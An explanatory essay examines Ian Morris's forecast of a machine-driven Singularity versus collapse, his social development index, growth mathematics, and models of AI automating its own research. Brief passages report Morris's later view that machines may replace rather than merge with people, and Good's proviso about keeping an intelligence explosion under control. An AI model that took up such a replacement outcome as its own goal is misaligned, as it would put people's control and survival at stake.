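# The forecast that AI and abundant energy will transform the world within fifty years

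## What the forecast says and the terms it uses

*Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), by the Stanford historian and archaeologist Ian Morris, is a history of the eastern and western ends of Eurasia since the last ice age. In the last chapter, Morris describes the twenty-first century as a race between two outcomes. One is a Singularity, a period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that life before it is no guide to life after it. The other is Nightfall, his name for a worldwide collapse.

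### Morris's forecast

Morris's forecast grew out of a debate among historians over whether events thousands of years ago had made Western dominance inevitable or whether it was a recent stroke of luck. He wanted a measure that would help settle the question, and he chose social development, which Morris (2013) defines as, roughly, a society's ability to get things done in the world. His index scores it from energy capture, the size of the largest city, information technology and war-making capacity. Once he had the scores, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he could extend the trends into the future. If the recent pace continues, the East will catch up with the West in 2103, though he cautioned listeners about the precision of that date.

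The height of the lines surprised Morris more than their crossing did. Societies gained about 900 points between the ice age and the present, and another century at the current pace would bring them to around 5,000. Morris calls that four times as much change as in the previous fifteen thousand years. The Long Now Foundation (2011), which promotes long-term thinking, put it at five times in its summary of a talk he gave. The gain would be about 4,100 points, or roughly four and a half times the earlier gain.

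The forecast gives a definite size for the change but almost no detail about its content, and he does not claim to know what a 5,000-point society would look like. He thinks that multiplying today's largest city, energy use and other measures by the same factor is easy but misses the point. He told 80,000 Hours that an ice-age hunter-gatherer could grasp the idea of an economy thirty times larger without realising that it meant permanent villages, new diseases, kings and a life spent ploughing.

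The book is less precise about timing than the index. Morris writes that a transformation greater than the industrial revolution may begin before 2050. For the Singularity to come before Nightfall, he says the world must avoid a great war, manage the changing climate and carry through a revolution in energy capture. Failing at any one of these could be enough to bring about Nightfall. Even if each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about 51 per cent.

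If the Singularity wins, development will rise until geography ceases "to mean anything at all". The phrase depends on an argument that Morris makes throughout the book and summarizes in an article for the magazine Prospect. Geography shapes how societies develop, but their development also changes what geography means. Western Europe's position on the Atlantic was a handicap until ships could cross the ocean, when it became a great advantage because Europe lay about half as far from the Americas as China did. Morris argues that these meanings are changing faster than ever in the twenty-first century, to the point where geography is losing meaning altogether. The article's examples are modest. Nuclear weapons, climate change, migration and epidemics are problems for the whole world, so which region leads may come to matter little.

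Readers have often taken the forecast to be stronger than it is. *the singularity vs nightfall* (2017), a blog post about the book, presents it as a forecast that AI and energy capture will make both geography and nations meaningless within fifty years. Morris gives 2050 as a date by which the transformation may have started, but his 5,000 points arrive only around the end of the century, so "within fifty years" confuses the start of the transformation with its outcome. He also says in the book that states will not fade away soon. He expects the contest over which part of the world is ahead to lose its importance, and states could remain long after that.

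The stronger reading has some basis in the text. In *The Next Giant Step for Humans*, an excerpt from the last chapter, Morris (2011) imagines historians in 2103 looking back on a shift from carbon-based to silicon-based intelligence. To them, it might seem obvious that the old regional traditions were bound to end in a single posthuman world civilisation. But the passage repeatedly uses "may" and "might", and it assumes that the Singularity has already happened.

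In the 2010 chapter, Morris forecast that human brains would merge with machines. By the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours, after OpenAI released GPT-4, he thought that this did not appear to be happening and that a machine intelligence might have little interest in sharing its existence with people. He still expected a transformation, but he no longer offered the assurance that humans would be part of the result.

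### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam reports this in one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word. A page later, he adds that von Neumann had also thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and had fortunately been wrong.

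The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the forecast in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later connected the word "Singularity" to this process. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) defined the Singularity as the point at which existing models of the world have to be discarded, and wrote that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and the biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if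 it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge held that a Singularity required superhuman intelligence. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In his view, von Neumann had still been imagining ordinary progress, only faster. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), published the same year as Morris's book, kept to the same dates and called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, which resembles Morris's own forecast.

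The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a general audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he extrapolated steady exponential progress in computing. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by about 2029 and merge with human minds by about 2045. Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for an event he can date by extending a trend, while Vinge uses it for a point beyond which extrapolation fails. Morris uses the word mostly in Kurzweil's sense when he extends his trend lines, and in Vinge's sense when he declines to describe where they lead.

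In 2026 the word acquired a looser use. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its foothills. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports both remarks. In November, Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) described a view among Silicon Valley's leaders that the world had entered a turning point, at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. This use of the word concerns the speed of change, whereas Good's loop required machines to improve their successors without human direction. Shivam points out that Altman had claimed only a "larval version" of that loop in a 2025 essay. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that the Singularity has arrived. There is no shared definition to settle the dispute, and the two experts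 consulted for van Rooyen's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) agreed on the test but disagreed on whether it had been met.

Morris's forecast requires more change than the usage of 2026 does. It concerns how people live, how much energy they can use and whether their location matters. Rapid progress in AI could be well under way before any of these had changed much.

### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and discontinuity

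Much of the argument over the forecast is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years. After ten doublings, or about 350 years, it is 1,024 times its original size. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is still finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500, the third 250, and each later one half as long as the one before. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … never exceeds 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit inside 2,000 years. The first ten take about 1,998 years, and all the rest happen in the remaining two.

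Exponential growth follows the rule dx/dt = gx, where x is the quantity and g is the fixed growth rate. The simplest hyperbolic rule is dx/dt = kx², in which the growth rate, kx, is proportional to x. Its solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which goes to infinity as the time t approaches the date T, the mathematical singularity. No population or economy can be infinite, so if a hyperbola fits the historical record, the fit must fail before T. The formula does not show whether it will fail through a transformation, a levelling-off or a crash.

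Morris's headline forecast, a rise from 900 points to 5,000 in a hundred years, amounts to exponential growth of about 1.7 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every forty years. Growth at that rate does not become infinite at any finite date. The Singularity is his judgement of what life at such a score would have to involve, and a reader could accept the arithmetic but reject the judgement. He also allows for acceleration. In the Prospect article, the East overtakes the West by 2100 if change continues at the twentieth century's rate, but as early as 2050 if the rate keeps rising as it has since the fifteenth century.

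On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave Morris an example of how much a change in the growth rate matters. A world economy that grows by 3.5 per cent a year is about 30 times larger after a century. If growth triples to 10.5 per cent, it is about 22,000 times larger.

Wiblin's example also separates two meanings of "discontinuity", or break in a trend. One is a jump in level far ahead of the earlier trend. An invention might deliver overnight what the old trend would have taken a hundred years to bring, after which growth continues at its former pace. The other is a lasting increase in the growth rate, which can be almost invisible at first. After one year at 10.5 per cent, Wiblin's economy is only 7 per cent larger than it would have been at the old rate. After ten years it is nearly twice as large, and after a hundred about 700 times as large. The absence of a sudden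 jump therefore does not show that no break has occurred.

A hyperbola needs neither kind of break, because it is smooth and its growth rate rises every year. Wiblin and Morris differ on whether past growth was smooth, though neither mentions the difference. Wiblin describes steps, with negligible growth among hunter-gatherers, faster growth after farming and faster growth again from about 1700 or 1800. Morris describes a growth rate that has itself been growing, over a span so long that he has to draw both axes of his graph in tenfold increments to make the pattern visible. If growth rose in steps, a further rise needs a new cause as large as farming or industry, but if it rose smoothly, acceleration is the normal pattern and a slowdown would need explaining.

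### Energy capture in familiar units

Energy capture is all the energy a society takes from its surroundings per person, including food, animal feed, fuel and electricity. Morris measures it in kilocalories per person per day, a unit better suited to food than to electricity. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day averages about 97 watts, roughly the power of an incandescent light bulb.

The forecast implies energy use on the order of a million kilocalories per person per day. That is about 48 kilowatts of continuous power, or 1,160 kilowatt-hours a day. It equals the food energy of 500 people, or the energy used by some twenty electric kettles boiling day and night. Only part of this would be household electricity, since the measure also includes energy used by farms, factories, transport and, by now, data centres.

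### Four positions

Morris argues that fifteen thousand years of rising development point to a transformation in this century, unless disaster comes first. A later, more economic argument is that AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, and that this loop could set off an explosion of growth regardless of the long historical trend. Those who expect gradual change answer that bottlenecks, meaning tasks and inputs that nobody can speed up, will hold AI to something like the pace of earlier technologies. Those who expect collapse argue that war, climate change or scarcity will break the trend before machines can transform the world. Morris adds that a comfortable middle course between transformation and collapse is not really available.

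These positions differ on whether past growth was exponential, hyperbolic or a series of steps, and on how abruptly farming and industry arrived. They also differ on how far energy capture can rise, and on whether places and states would matter less if it did. A further question, and an awkward one, is how earlier forecasts of this kind turned out. The window Vinge gave for his forecast closes in 2030.

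## The case from fifteen thousand years of rising social development

Morris bases his case for a transformation in this century on the scores of his social development index. *Social Development* (Morris, 2010), the technical supplement to his book, defines social development as all the tools, institutions and ideas with which people feed and house themselves, explain the world, settle disputes, extend their power over other communities and resist other communities' attempts to do the same. He does not use the term as praise. Modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan, he writes, but that does not make its people wiser or happier.

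### Scoring a society

Social development is too broad to measure directly, so Morris adapted the approach of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which reduces a country's performance to life expectancy, wages and education. He looked for the smallest set of traits that would cover his definition. Each had to be relevant, free of cultural taste, independent of the others, well documented, fairly uncontroversial among specialists and convenient to use. He excluded great art and literature because judgments of them depend on cultural taste. He chose energy capture, the size of the largest city (as a proxy for organisation), war-making capacity and information technology.

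For each date, Morris scores only the most developed part of each region, its core, because an average for the whole West in 1900 would combine industrial England with the Russian countryside and Australian ranches. The Western core was at the eastern end of the Mediterranean for most of its history, moved north and west after 1400, and was in North America by 2000. Because the scores cover only the core, they can rise while life for most people hardly changes.

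Each trait carries up to 250 points, so the maximum for the year 2000 is 1,000. Morris weights the traits equally because he sees no reason to prefer one, and he gives 250 points to the highest level on record. Morris (2013), in *The Measure of Civilization*, a Carnegie Council talk about his book of that name, works through the scores for cities. Tokyo, the largest city in the world in 2000 with 26.7 million people, gets all 250 points, so one point represents 106,800 residents. New York, with 16.7 million, gives the West 156.37 points. A century earlier, London scored 61.8 points with 6.6 million people, and Tokyo scored a little over 16 with 1.75 million. The smallest unit is a hundredth of a point, or about a thousand people, roughly the size of the largest Eastern settlement in 4000 BCE. Before that the East scores zero for organisation, which Morris admits is a distortion.

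In 2000, the West scored the maximum for energy, weapons and information. New York's 156 points brought the West's total to 906, compared with 565 for the East.

### Why the curve points to a transformation

Eastern and Western scores follow broadly the same path for fifteen thousand years, although the two cores had little contact for much of that time. This is some evidence that the rise has general causes rather than being one culture's luck.

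Morris also gives an account of those causes. When the ice age ended, hunter-gatherer populations grew until they pressed on the supply of wild food. Most societies found no way out, but perhaps one in ten domesticated plants and animals, and their numbers grew so much that they took over nearly everyone else. Farming societies later reached their own limits, and industry got a few of them past those, with the same result. In the talk, Morris says that if Britain had not industrialised just before 1800, some other society would almost certainly have done so within a hundred years. He thinks even Genghis Khan changed little in the long run, since plenty of other steppe leaders were also invading China. On this view, the trend can survive many failures and accidents because only one society has to succeed.

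Morris argues that someone who expects the next century to resemble the present is also extrapolating, and from a much shorter record. He told 80,000 Hours the story of a turkey that gets its corn every morning, concludes after some 300 days that it is safe, and walks out of the coop on Thanksgiving to be killed. The story also counts against Morris's own forecast, since the turkey was relying on a trend too. He accepts this and says that a forecaster has to understand the forces that break trends as well as the ones that drive them. The long-run record includes several collapses that lasted for centuries.

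Morris then projects a score of about 5,000 points for both regions in 2103. He takes this to mean cities of 140 million people and energy capture of 1.3 million kilocalories per person per day. In The Daily Beast's *Ian Morris's Big Idea* (2013), he says the date is "highly unlikely" to come true but is useful for making people ask what might happen instead.

The argument does not depend on the projection being accurate. If only a quarter of the projected gain arrives, this century will still add more points than the previous fifteen thousand years. A sceptic who rejects the conclusion that something very large is coming has to argue either that growth will slow drastically or that the points do not measure anything that matters.

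### A straight line or a constant percentage

Morris's projection cannot be a straight line in points, although he described it as linear in 2013 and again in 2023. The appendix to his 2010 book puts the West at about 170 points in 1900, so the West gained some 736 points in the twentieth century. Another 736 would bring it to about 1,640 in 2100, far short of 5,000. The East would also never catch up. It scored 565 in 2000, so it gained at most 565 points over the century, and on straight lines it would fall further behind every year.

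The two regions can meet at 5,000 in 2103 only if each grows by a constant percentage, about 1.7 per cent a year for the West and 2.1 per cent for the East. Growth from 170 to 906 in a hundred years is also 1.7 per cent a year. Morris's lines are straight only on a graph whose vertical axis rises in tenfold steps, like the graph he uses for the whole fifteen thousand years.

This would be a quibble about a word if the four traits had grown at similar rates. They had not.

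| Western score | 1900 | 2000 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 100 | 250 | 0.9% |
| Largest city | 62 | 156 | 0.9% |
| Weapons and information together | about 8 | 500 | about 4.2% |
| Total | about 170 | 906 | 1.7% |

Two thirds of the century's gain came from weapons and information, which had contributed almost nothing before. No single trait grew at 1.7 per cent, which is the average growth rate of two slow traits and two very fast ones. If each trait kept growing at its own rate after 2000, energy would reach about 625 points in 2100 and New York's size about 400, while weapons and information together would pass 30,000.

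Morris pictures cities of 140 million people and energy use of 1.3 million kilocalories in 2103. Both are between five and six times the highest levels of 2000, roughly the factor by which the total score grows, so he has spread the growth evenly over the traits. Energy capture would have to rise almost twice as fast as it did in the twentieth century, the century of oil and electrification, while weapons and computers would advance at less than half their earlier pace. At its twentieth-century rate, energy capture would reach about 590,000 kilocalories by 2103, less than half of his figure.

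Projecting from the same scores for 1900 and 2000 gives about 1,600, 5,000 or more than 30,000 points for the end of the century, depending on which quantity is assumed to grow steadily. Even the lowest projection implies a rise over this century four fifths as large as the entire rise from the ice age to 2000. But the figure of 5,000 deserves little weight, and the figures for cities and energy deserve even less.

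### The first quarter-century

Morris called his assumption conservative because development seemed to him to be speeding up in the first dozen years of the century. His assumption can now be checked against twenty-six years. On the path to 5,000 points, the West should score about 1,400 in 2026, the largest city should have about 41 million people, and energy capture in the leading society should have risen from roughly 230,000 to about 356,000 kilocalories per person per day.

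The largest city's population seems to match the forecast, largely because of a change of definition. In its 2025 estimates, the United Nations made Jakarta the world's largest city, with nearly 42 million residents. The UN now draws city boundaries by population density, the same way in every country, whereas an earlier edition used national definitions and counted only about 11 million people in Jakarta. Morris put Tokyo at 26.7 million in 2000, but the older UN series already had it at more than 34 million, and later at about 37 million. That is a rise of less than a tenth, while the forecast path requires about 50 per cent. New York, which supplies the Western score, would need nearly 26 million people by now to be on that path, but it has grown only slightly.

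Energy has gone the wrong way. Americans use about a fifth less primary energy per person than they did in 2000.

Computing has gone far beyond the path. The fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list performed about 5 trillion calculations a second in late 2000 and 1.8 billion billion in late 2025, more than 300,000 times as many. That increase is hard to convert into points. Morris scored information technology by combining the spread of literacy and numeracy with a multiplier for the speed and reach of the available technology. Nearly everyone in the Western core could already read in 2000, so any later increase in the score has to come from the multiplier, which the scorer chooses.

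Weapons are as difficult to measure. Since 2000, the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 30,000 to about 12,000, but world military spending has roughly doubled after inflation. Cheap drones and precise missiles have also changed what armies can do with the money.

A fall of a fifth takes the energy score down to about 200 points, and New York's size adds perhaps 160 or 170. For the total to reach 1,400, weapons and information would together have to score more than 1,000, twice their total in 2000. Someone impressed by the AI systems of 2026 could easily award that many points, but not someone who wanted the index to rest on things that can be counted. Either way, growth this century has so far been lopsided. Information has gained enormously, but the energy available to each person in the leading economy has not risen, although Morris made a revolution in energy capture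 one of the conditions for a Singularity.

### Pomeranz's objections and Morris's replies

Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, is among those Morris argues against because they date the West's lead to the last few centuries. In his review of the book, *How Big Should Historians Think?* (2011), Pomeranz accepts that a crude index is better than none and that he could not easily name four better traits, but he denies that these traits measure what Morris says they measure.

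He calls it power. Power differs from welfare: the armies of eighteenth-century Prussia would have destroyed any Roman legion, but Prussians were not clearly better off than Romans. It also differs from control over one's surroundings. Hunter-gatherers, who score close to nothing, could reshape whole landscapes with fire, and control has to last for some time, which the capacity to destroy things does not guarantee. Morris's own definition partly supports this view, since two of its clauses concern extending power over other communities and resisting theirs. The change of name weakens the forecast less than it might seem to, because a Singularity would be a change in power whatever it did for welfare. But it does mean that a society with a score of 5,000 might not be able to sustain that level.

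Pomeranz's second complaint is that energy dominates the score, making up 75 to 90 per cent of the total at most dates before the industrial revolution. In 1800 the West captured 6 per cent more energy per person than the East, which gave it a lead of about two points. That is more than four times what the West gained for all its progress in warfare between 3000 BCE, before chariots and iron weapons, and the age of Napoleon. Energy is also only a rough guide to what a society can do. In 2008, Pomeranz notes, Canada used twice as much per head as Japan, and North Korea nearly twice as much as the Philippines.

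This objection is stronger than Pomeranz made it. Before 1800, the curve mostly tracks energy. By 2000, more than half of the Western score comes from weapons and information. The index's main component changes during the same century from which the projection takes its growth rate, so the long early part of the curve and its steep end largely measure different things.

Morris defends his scores most fully in *The Measure of Civilization*. In his talk about the book, he concedes that the graph is certainly wrong and says it is more useful to ask how wrong. When he raises all the Western scores by 10 per cent and lowers all the Eastern ones by the same amount, or does the reverse, the broad pattern survives. At 20 per cent the results become absurd. One version puts ancient Rome ahead of Japan in 1900, and the other keeps China ahead of Britain during the Opium War. He concludes that his errors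 must be smaller than 20 per cent.

The test works well for judging which region led, but it hardly bears on the forecast, because an error that inflates every Western score by the same percentage leaves the growth rate unchanged. Only errors that differ between dates matter. If the true score for 1900 were 20 per cent higher than Morris's, the projection for 2100 would drop from about 4,800 points to about 4,000; if it were 20 per cent lower, the projection would rise to about 6,000. The forecast therefore survives sizeable mistakes in the evidence, but it depends on the choice of traits and the decision to add them up.

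Pomeranz would have preferred to measure the share of people living in towns rather than the size of the largest city. Morris defends city size by arguing that, though ancient Rome was a nightmare to live in, sustaining a million inhabitants took more organisation than any earlier society could manage. When a listener suggested that information technology might let people spread out, making a huge city a sign of poor organisation, Morris agreed that indexes like his might look like a joke in twenty or thirty years. He compared himself with Thomas Malthus, who concluded, just as the industrial revolution was beginning, that the human condition could never improve.

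Some independent evidence suggests that development can be measured on a single scale. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues analysed Seshat, a databank in which researchers record facts about past societies in a standard form. They took 51 variables for 414 societies in 30 regions and grouped them into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of administration, writing and money. The nine rose and fell together so closely that one dimension captured about three quarters of the variation. Energy and weapons were not among them, so the problem that Pomeranz found in Morris's scores does not affect this result. But nearly all of the societies were preindustrial, so the analysis supports the long, slow part of Morris's curve and provides little evidence about the steep part.

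The objection that matters most for the forecast concerns the timing of the great break in history. Morris puts it in the near future and argues that nothing in the past few centuries changed history's basic dynamics. But Pomeranz points out that Morris's own index behaved quite differently in the last one or two hundred years than it had before.

The scores support Pomeranz. The West rose from about 4 points at the end of the ice age to the low forties around 1770, a tenfold increase in nearly 16,000 years, or about 0.015 per cent a year. At that pace the twenty-first century would add 13 points, compared with about 4,000 at the twentieth century's pace. Almost the whole forecast therefore comes from the last hundred years of the record, and the earlier years serve only as a comparison.

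Morris acknowledged the spike in his talk and attributed it to the industrial revolution, when coal and then oil multiplied the energy people could use. He said the revolution had almost certainly changed the nature of societies as well as their scores. He can still argue for the long view that industrialization was the second time a few societies had broken through a limit that stopped all the others, and that a third time would fit the pattern. This is a fair argument, but it differs from the projection because it rests on two cases and gives no growth rate or date.

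### What Morris had changed by 2023

By his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris had become less committed to the projection but more confident about the transformation. He said there was every reason to think that the future would not continue the recent past in a straight line. He told the podcast that the growth rate has itself been growing. If so, a constant 1.7 per cent is too low, and social development should reach 5,000 points before 2103. The computing figures show ample evidence of this acceleration, though the American energy figures show none. He also expected the boundaries of humanity as people know it to end within a hundred years, in a change as abrupt as the arrival of farming or industry.

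In a larger revision, he came to doubt that people and machines would merge and thought it more likely that machines would replace people. After a merger, whatever reached 5,000 points would in some sense be descended from the societies he had been scoring.

The index is poorly suited to a world in which machines have replaced people. It measures energy per person, residents per city and literacy, all on the assumption that people do the work. An economy of many machines and very few people would capture a vast amount of energy per person and might have no large cities. Its total score would depend mainly on how few people remained, because the energy is divided by population.

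## The case from machines that do research

If machines can do the research that produces better machines, progress could speed up from its current level, even if social development had been flat since the ice age. This argument doesn't depend on a long historical record, unlike Morris's, which uses fifteen thousand years of social development scores to argue that a transformation is near.

### Good's loop and Kurzweil's line

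I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines better than people at design would design still better machines. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it stayed under their control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as a property of a whole research operation involving AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. Each round of improvement must add to the capacity for the next, but the loop does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

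Such feedback is common, however. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips, and this has not caused an explosion. Good left out the possibility that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A machine twice as good at design might face a problem three times as hard, which would slow the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects his "unquestionably" for this reason.

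Ray Kurzweil's argument does rest on a trend, though a much shorter one than Morris's. He plots how many calculations per second a dollar buys, from the electromechanical calculators of the early twentieth century through vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The line kept rising through each change of technology, so he expects it to keep rising after today's chips are replaced. He then estimates the computing power of a human brain and extends the line to find when affordable machines will match it. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept his earlier dates of 2029 and 2045. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to computers.

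The step from hardware to ability is the doubtful one, since cheap computing is not enough without the right programs. It looks less doubtful than it did in 2005, because AI developers have found that models trained with more computing power usually become more capable. But Kurzweil's trend could continue with human engineers doing all the work, while the acceleration Good described starts when machines can do that work without them.

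### The research equation

Economists have a standard way to express the race between better researchers and harder problems. Let A be the level of technology and E the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^φ

The left side is how much technology improves in a year. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress depends on the number of researchers. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because some researchers hinder each other or duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if knowledge helps researchers find more, and negative if the easy ideas have already been found.

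As long as people do the research and φ is below 1, technology can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers also keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this has been true in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI could change where the effort comes from. Suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software and that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so effort is proportional to A. Writing E = cA, where c is a constant, and substituting it into the equation gives

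dA/dt = c^λ × A^(λ + φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1)

How the growth rate changes depends on λ + φ. If the sum is more than 1, the last exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. This hyperbolic growth leads to a mathematical singularity. If the sum is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, although A never stops rising.

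This example uses one case above the threshold, with λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, and one below it, with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.25. In both, A is 1 today and starts out growing at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. After t years, A = 1/(1 − t/8)⁴ above the threshold and A = (1 + t/8)⁴ below it. The table compares both cases with steady growth at the same initial rate.

| Software efficiency, as a multiple of today's | Years needed if λ + φ = 1.25 | Years needed if λ + φ = 1 | Years needed if λ + φ = 0.75 |
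|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 256 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| 4,096 | 7 | 17 | 56 |
| 65,536 | 7.5 | 22 | 120 |

Above the threshold, each doubling takes about 16 per cent less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity after eight years, while below it each doubling takes 19 per cent longer. A loop below the threshold can still be very fast by ordinary standards, since a sixteenfold gain in eight years would transform most industries. The two cases are also hard to tell apart early on, because uncertainty about the starting rate could easily hide the gap between them. After two years, software is 3.2 times as efficient above the threshold and 2.4 times as efficient below it.

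Researchers often use an equivalent test, the ratio λ/(1 − φ). It is how many times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Growth keeps accelerating if the ratio is above 1. The ratio is 1.5 in the faster example and 0.67 in the slower one.

The equation's least believable feature is that it treats research effort as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, so a gain in efficiency is like adding more automated researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that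 AI can do at all. More AI researchers cannot make up for a task that none of them can do, so people would have to keep doing that task, at human speed, until AI could do it.

### Robots that build robots

Better software alone would not provide more energy, housing or transport. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, describe how the loop could spread to the physical economy. First, AI would take over planning and engineering and direct people in manual work. The two think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the manual workers, so that mines, factories and power plants could build more of themselves without depending on human labor. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such an economy could double about once a year with roughly today's physical technology. Much later,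 molecular-scale machines might shorten the doubling time to weeks or days.

A stock of robots that copies itself once a year grows exponentially. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if research also keeps shortening the copying time. Over a decade the distinction hardly matters, because ten annual doublings multiply the stock by about a thousand. Morris's projection of 1.3 million kilocalories per person for 2103 is less than three doublings from what Americans use now. A robot economy whose power plants kept pace would reach that level in about three years, if no physical limit stopped it first.

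Several heads of AI companies have made the same connection between AI and energy. In the 2025 essay that mentions a "larval version" of self-improvement, Sam Altman forecasts that both intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots then running the whole supply chain and building more robots, chip plants and data centres. When Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, he proposed launching vast numbers of solar-powered satellites to serve as data centres. Demis Hassabis has spoken of "radical abundance" and hopes that AI will help make fusion power work.

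Morris considered a revolution in energy capture a condition for the Singularity, whereas Altman and Hassabis expect AI to help bring that revolution about. So far, AI companies have shown that they need much more electricity, but they have not yet shown that their systems can supply it.

### Growth rates in the economic models

Economists usually call growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent, the economy doubles in under three years.

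Two of the best-known studies are dated because they predate AI agents that do research. Davidson examined the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021. For most of history, larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. That loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output directly into more AI workers. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson saw a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2100. His overall probability of explosive growth by then was lower, at least one in ten, because he was far from sure that such AI would cause it.

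Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found growth of about ten times the present rate plausible if AI could substitute for human labour across the economy, but they thought high confidence unwarranted. Potlogea and Ho explain the mechanism in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). Investment can expand an AI workforce much faster than families can expand a human one. If doubling labour and capital more than doubles output, because a bigger economy produces more ideas, growth leads to faster growth. Even without that effect, the AI workforce might grow fast enough to raise annual economic growth above 30 per cent.

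*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, simulates a loop in which investment pays for chips and research, these allow AI to take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, world economic growth passes 20 per cent a year when AI can do 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and 30 per cent a year when it can do between 50 and 70 per cent of them. If there is less investment and displaced workers do not move into other tasks, growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

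These results are useful for showing how automation could drive growth, but not for predicting when. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. These figures are too high partly because GATE treats software as a perfect substitute for workers in every task, including those that would need a robot.

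A different model, from the American policy research organisation RAND, produces much lower growth. RAND compared a world in which AI only assists workers with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, which RAND treats as an upper bound on the benefit. So replacing human labour does not by itself produce explosive growth in every model. The result also depends on how fast the AI workforce can expand and how much the remaining bottlenecks slow the rest of the economy.

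### AI doing research in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is the most detailed published account of AI at work inside a laboratory. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

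These figures measure capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and may overstate it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. People still supplied most of the ideas. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its main training, credited people with every core idea they named for the company's two latest flagship models. For the newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the main training run described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

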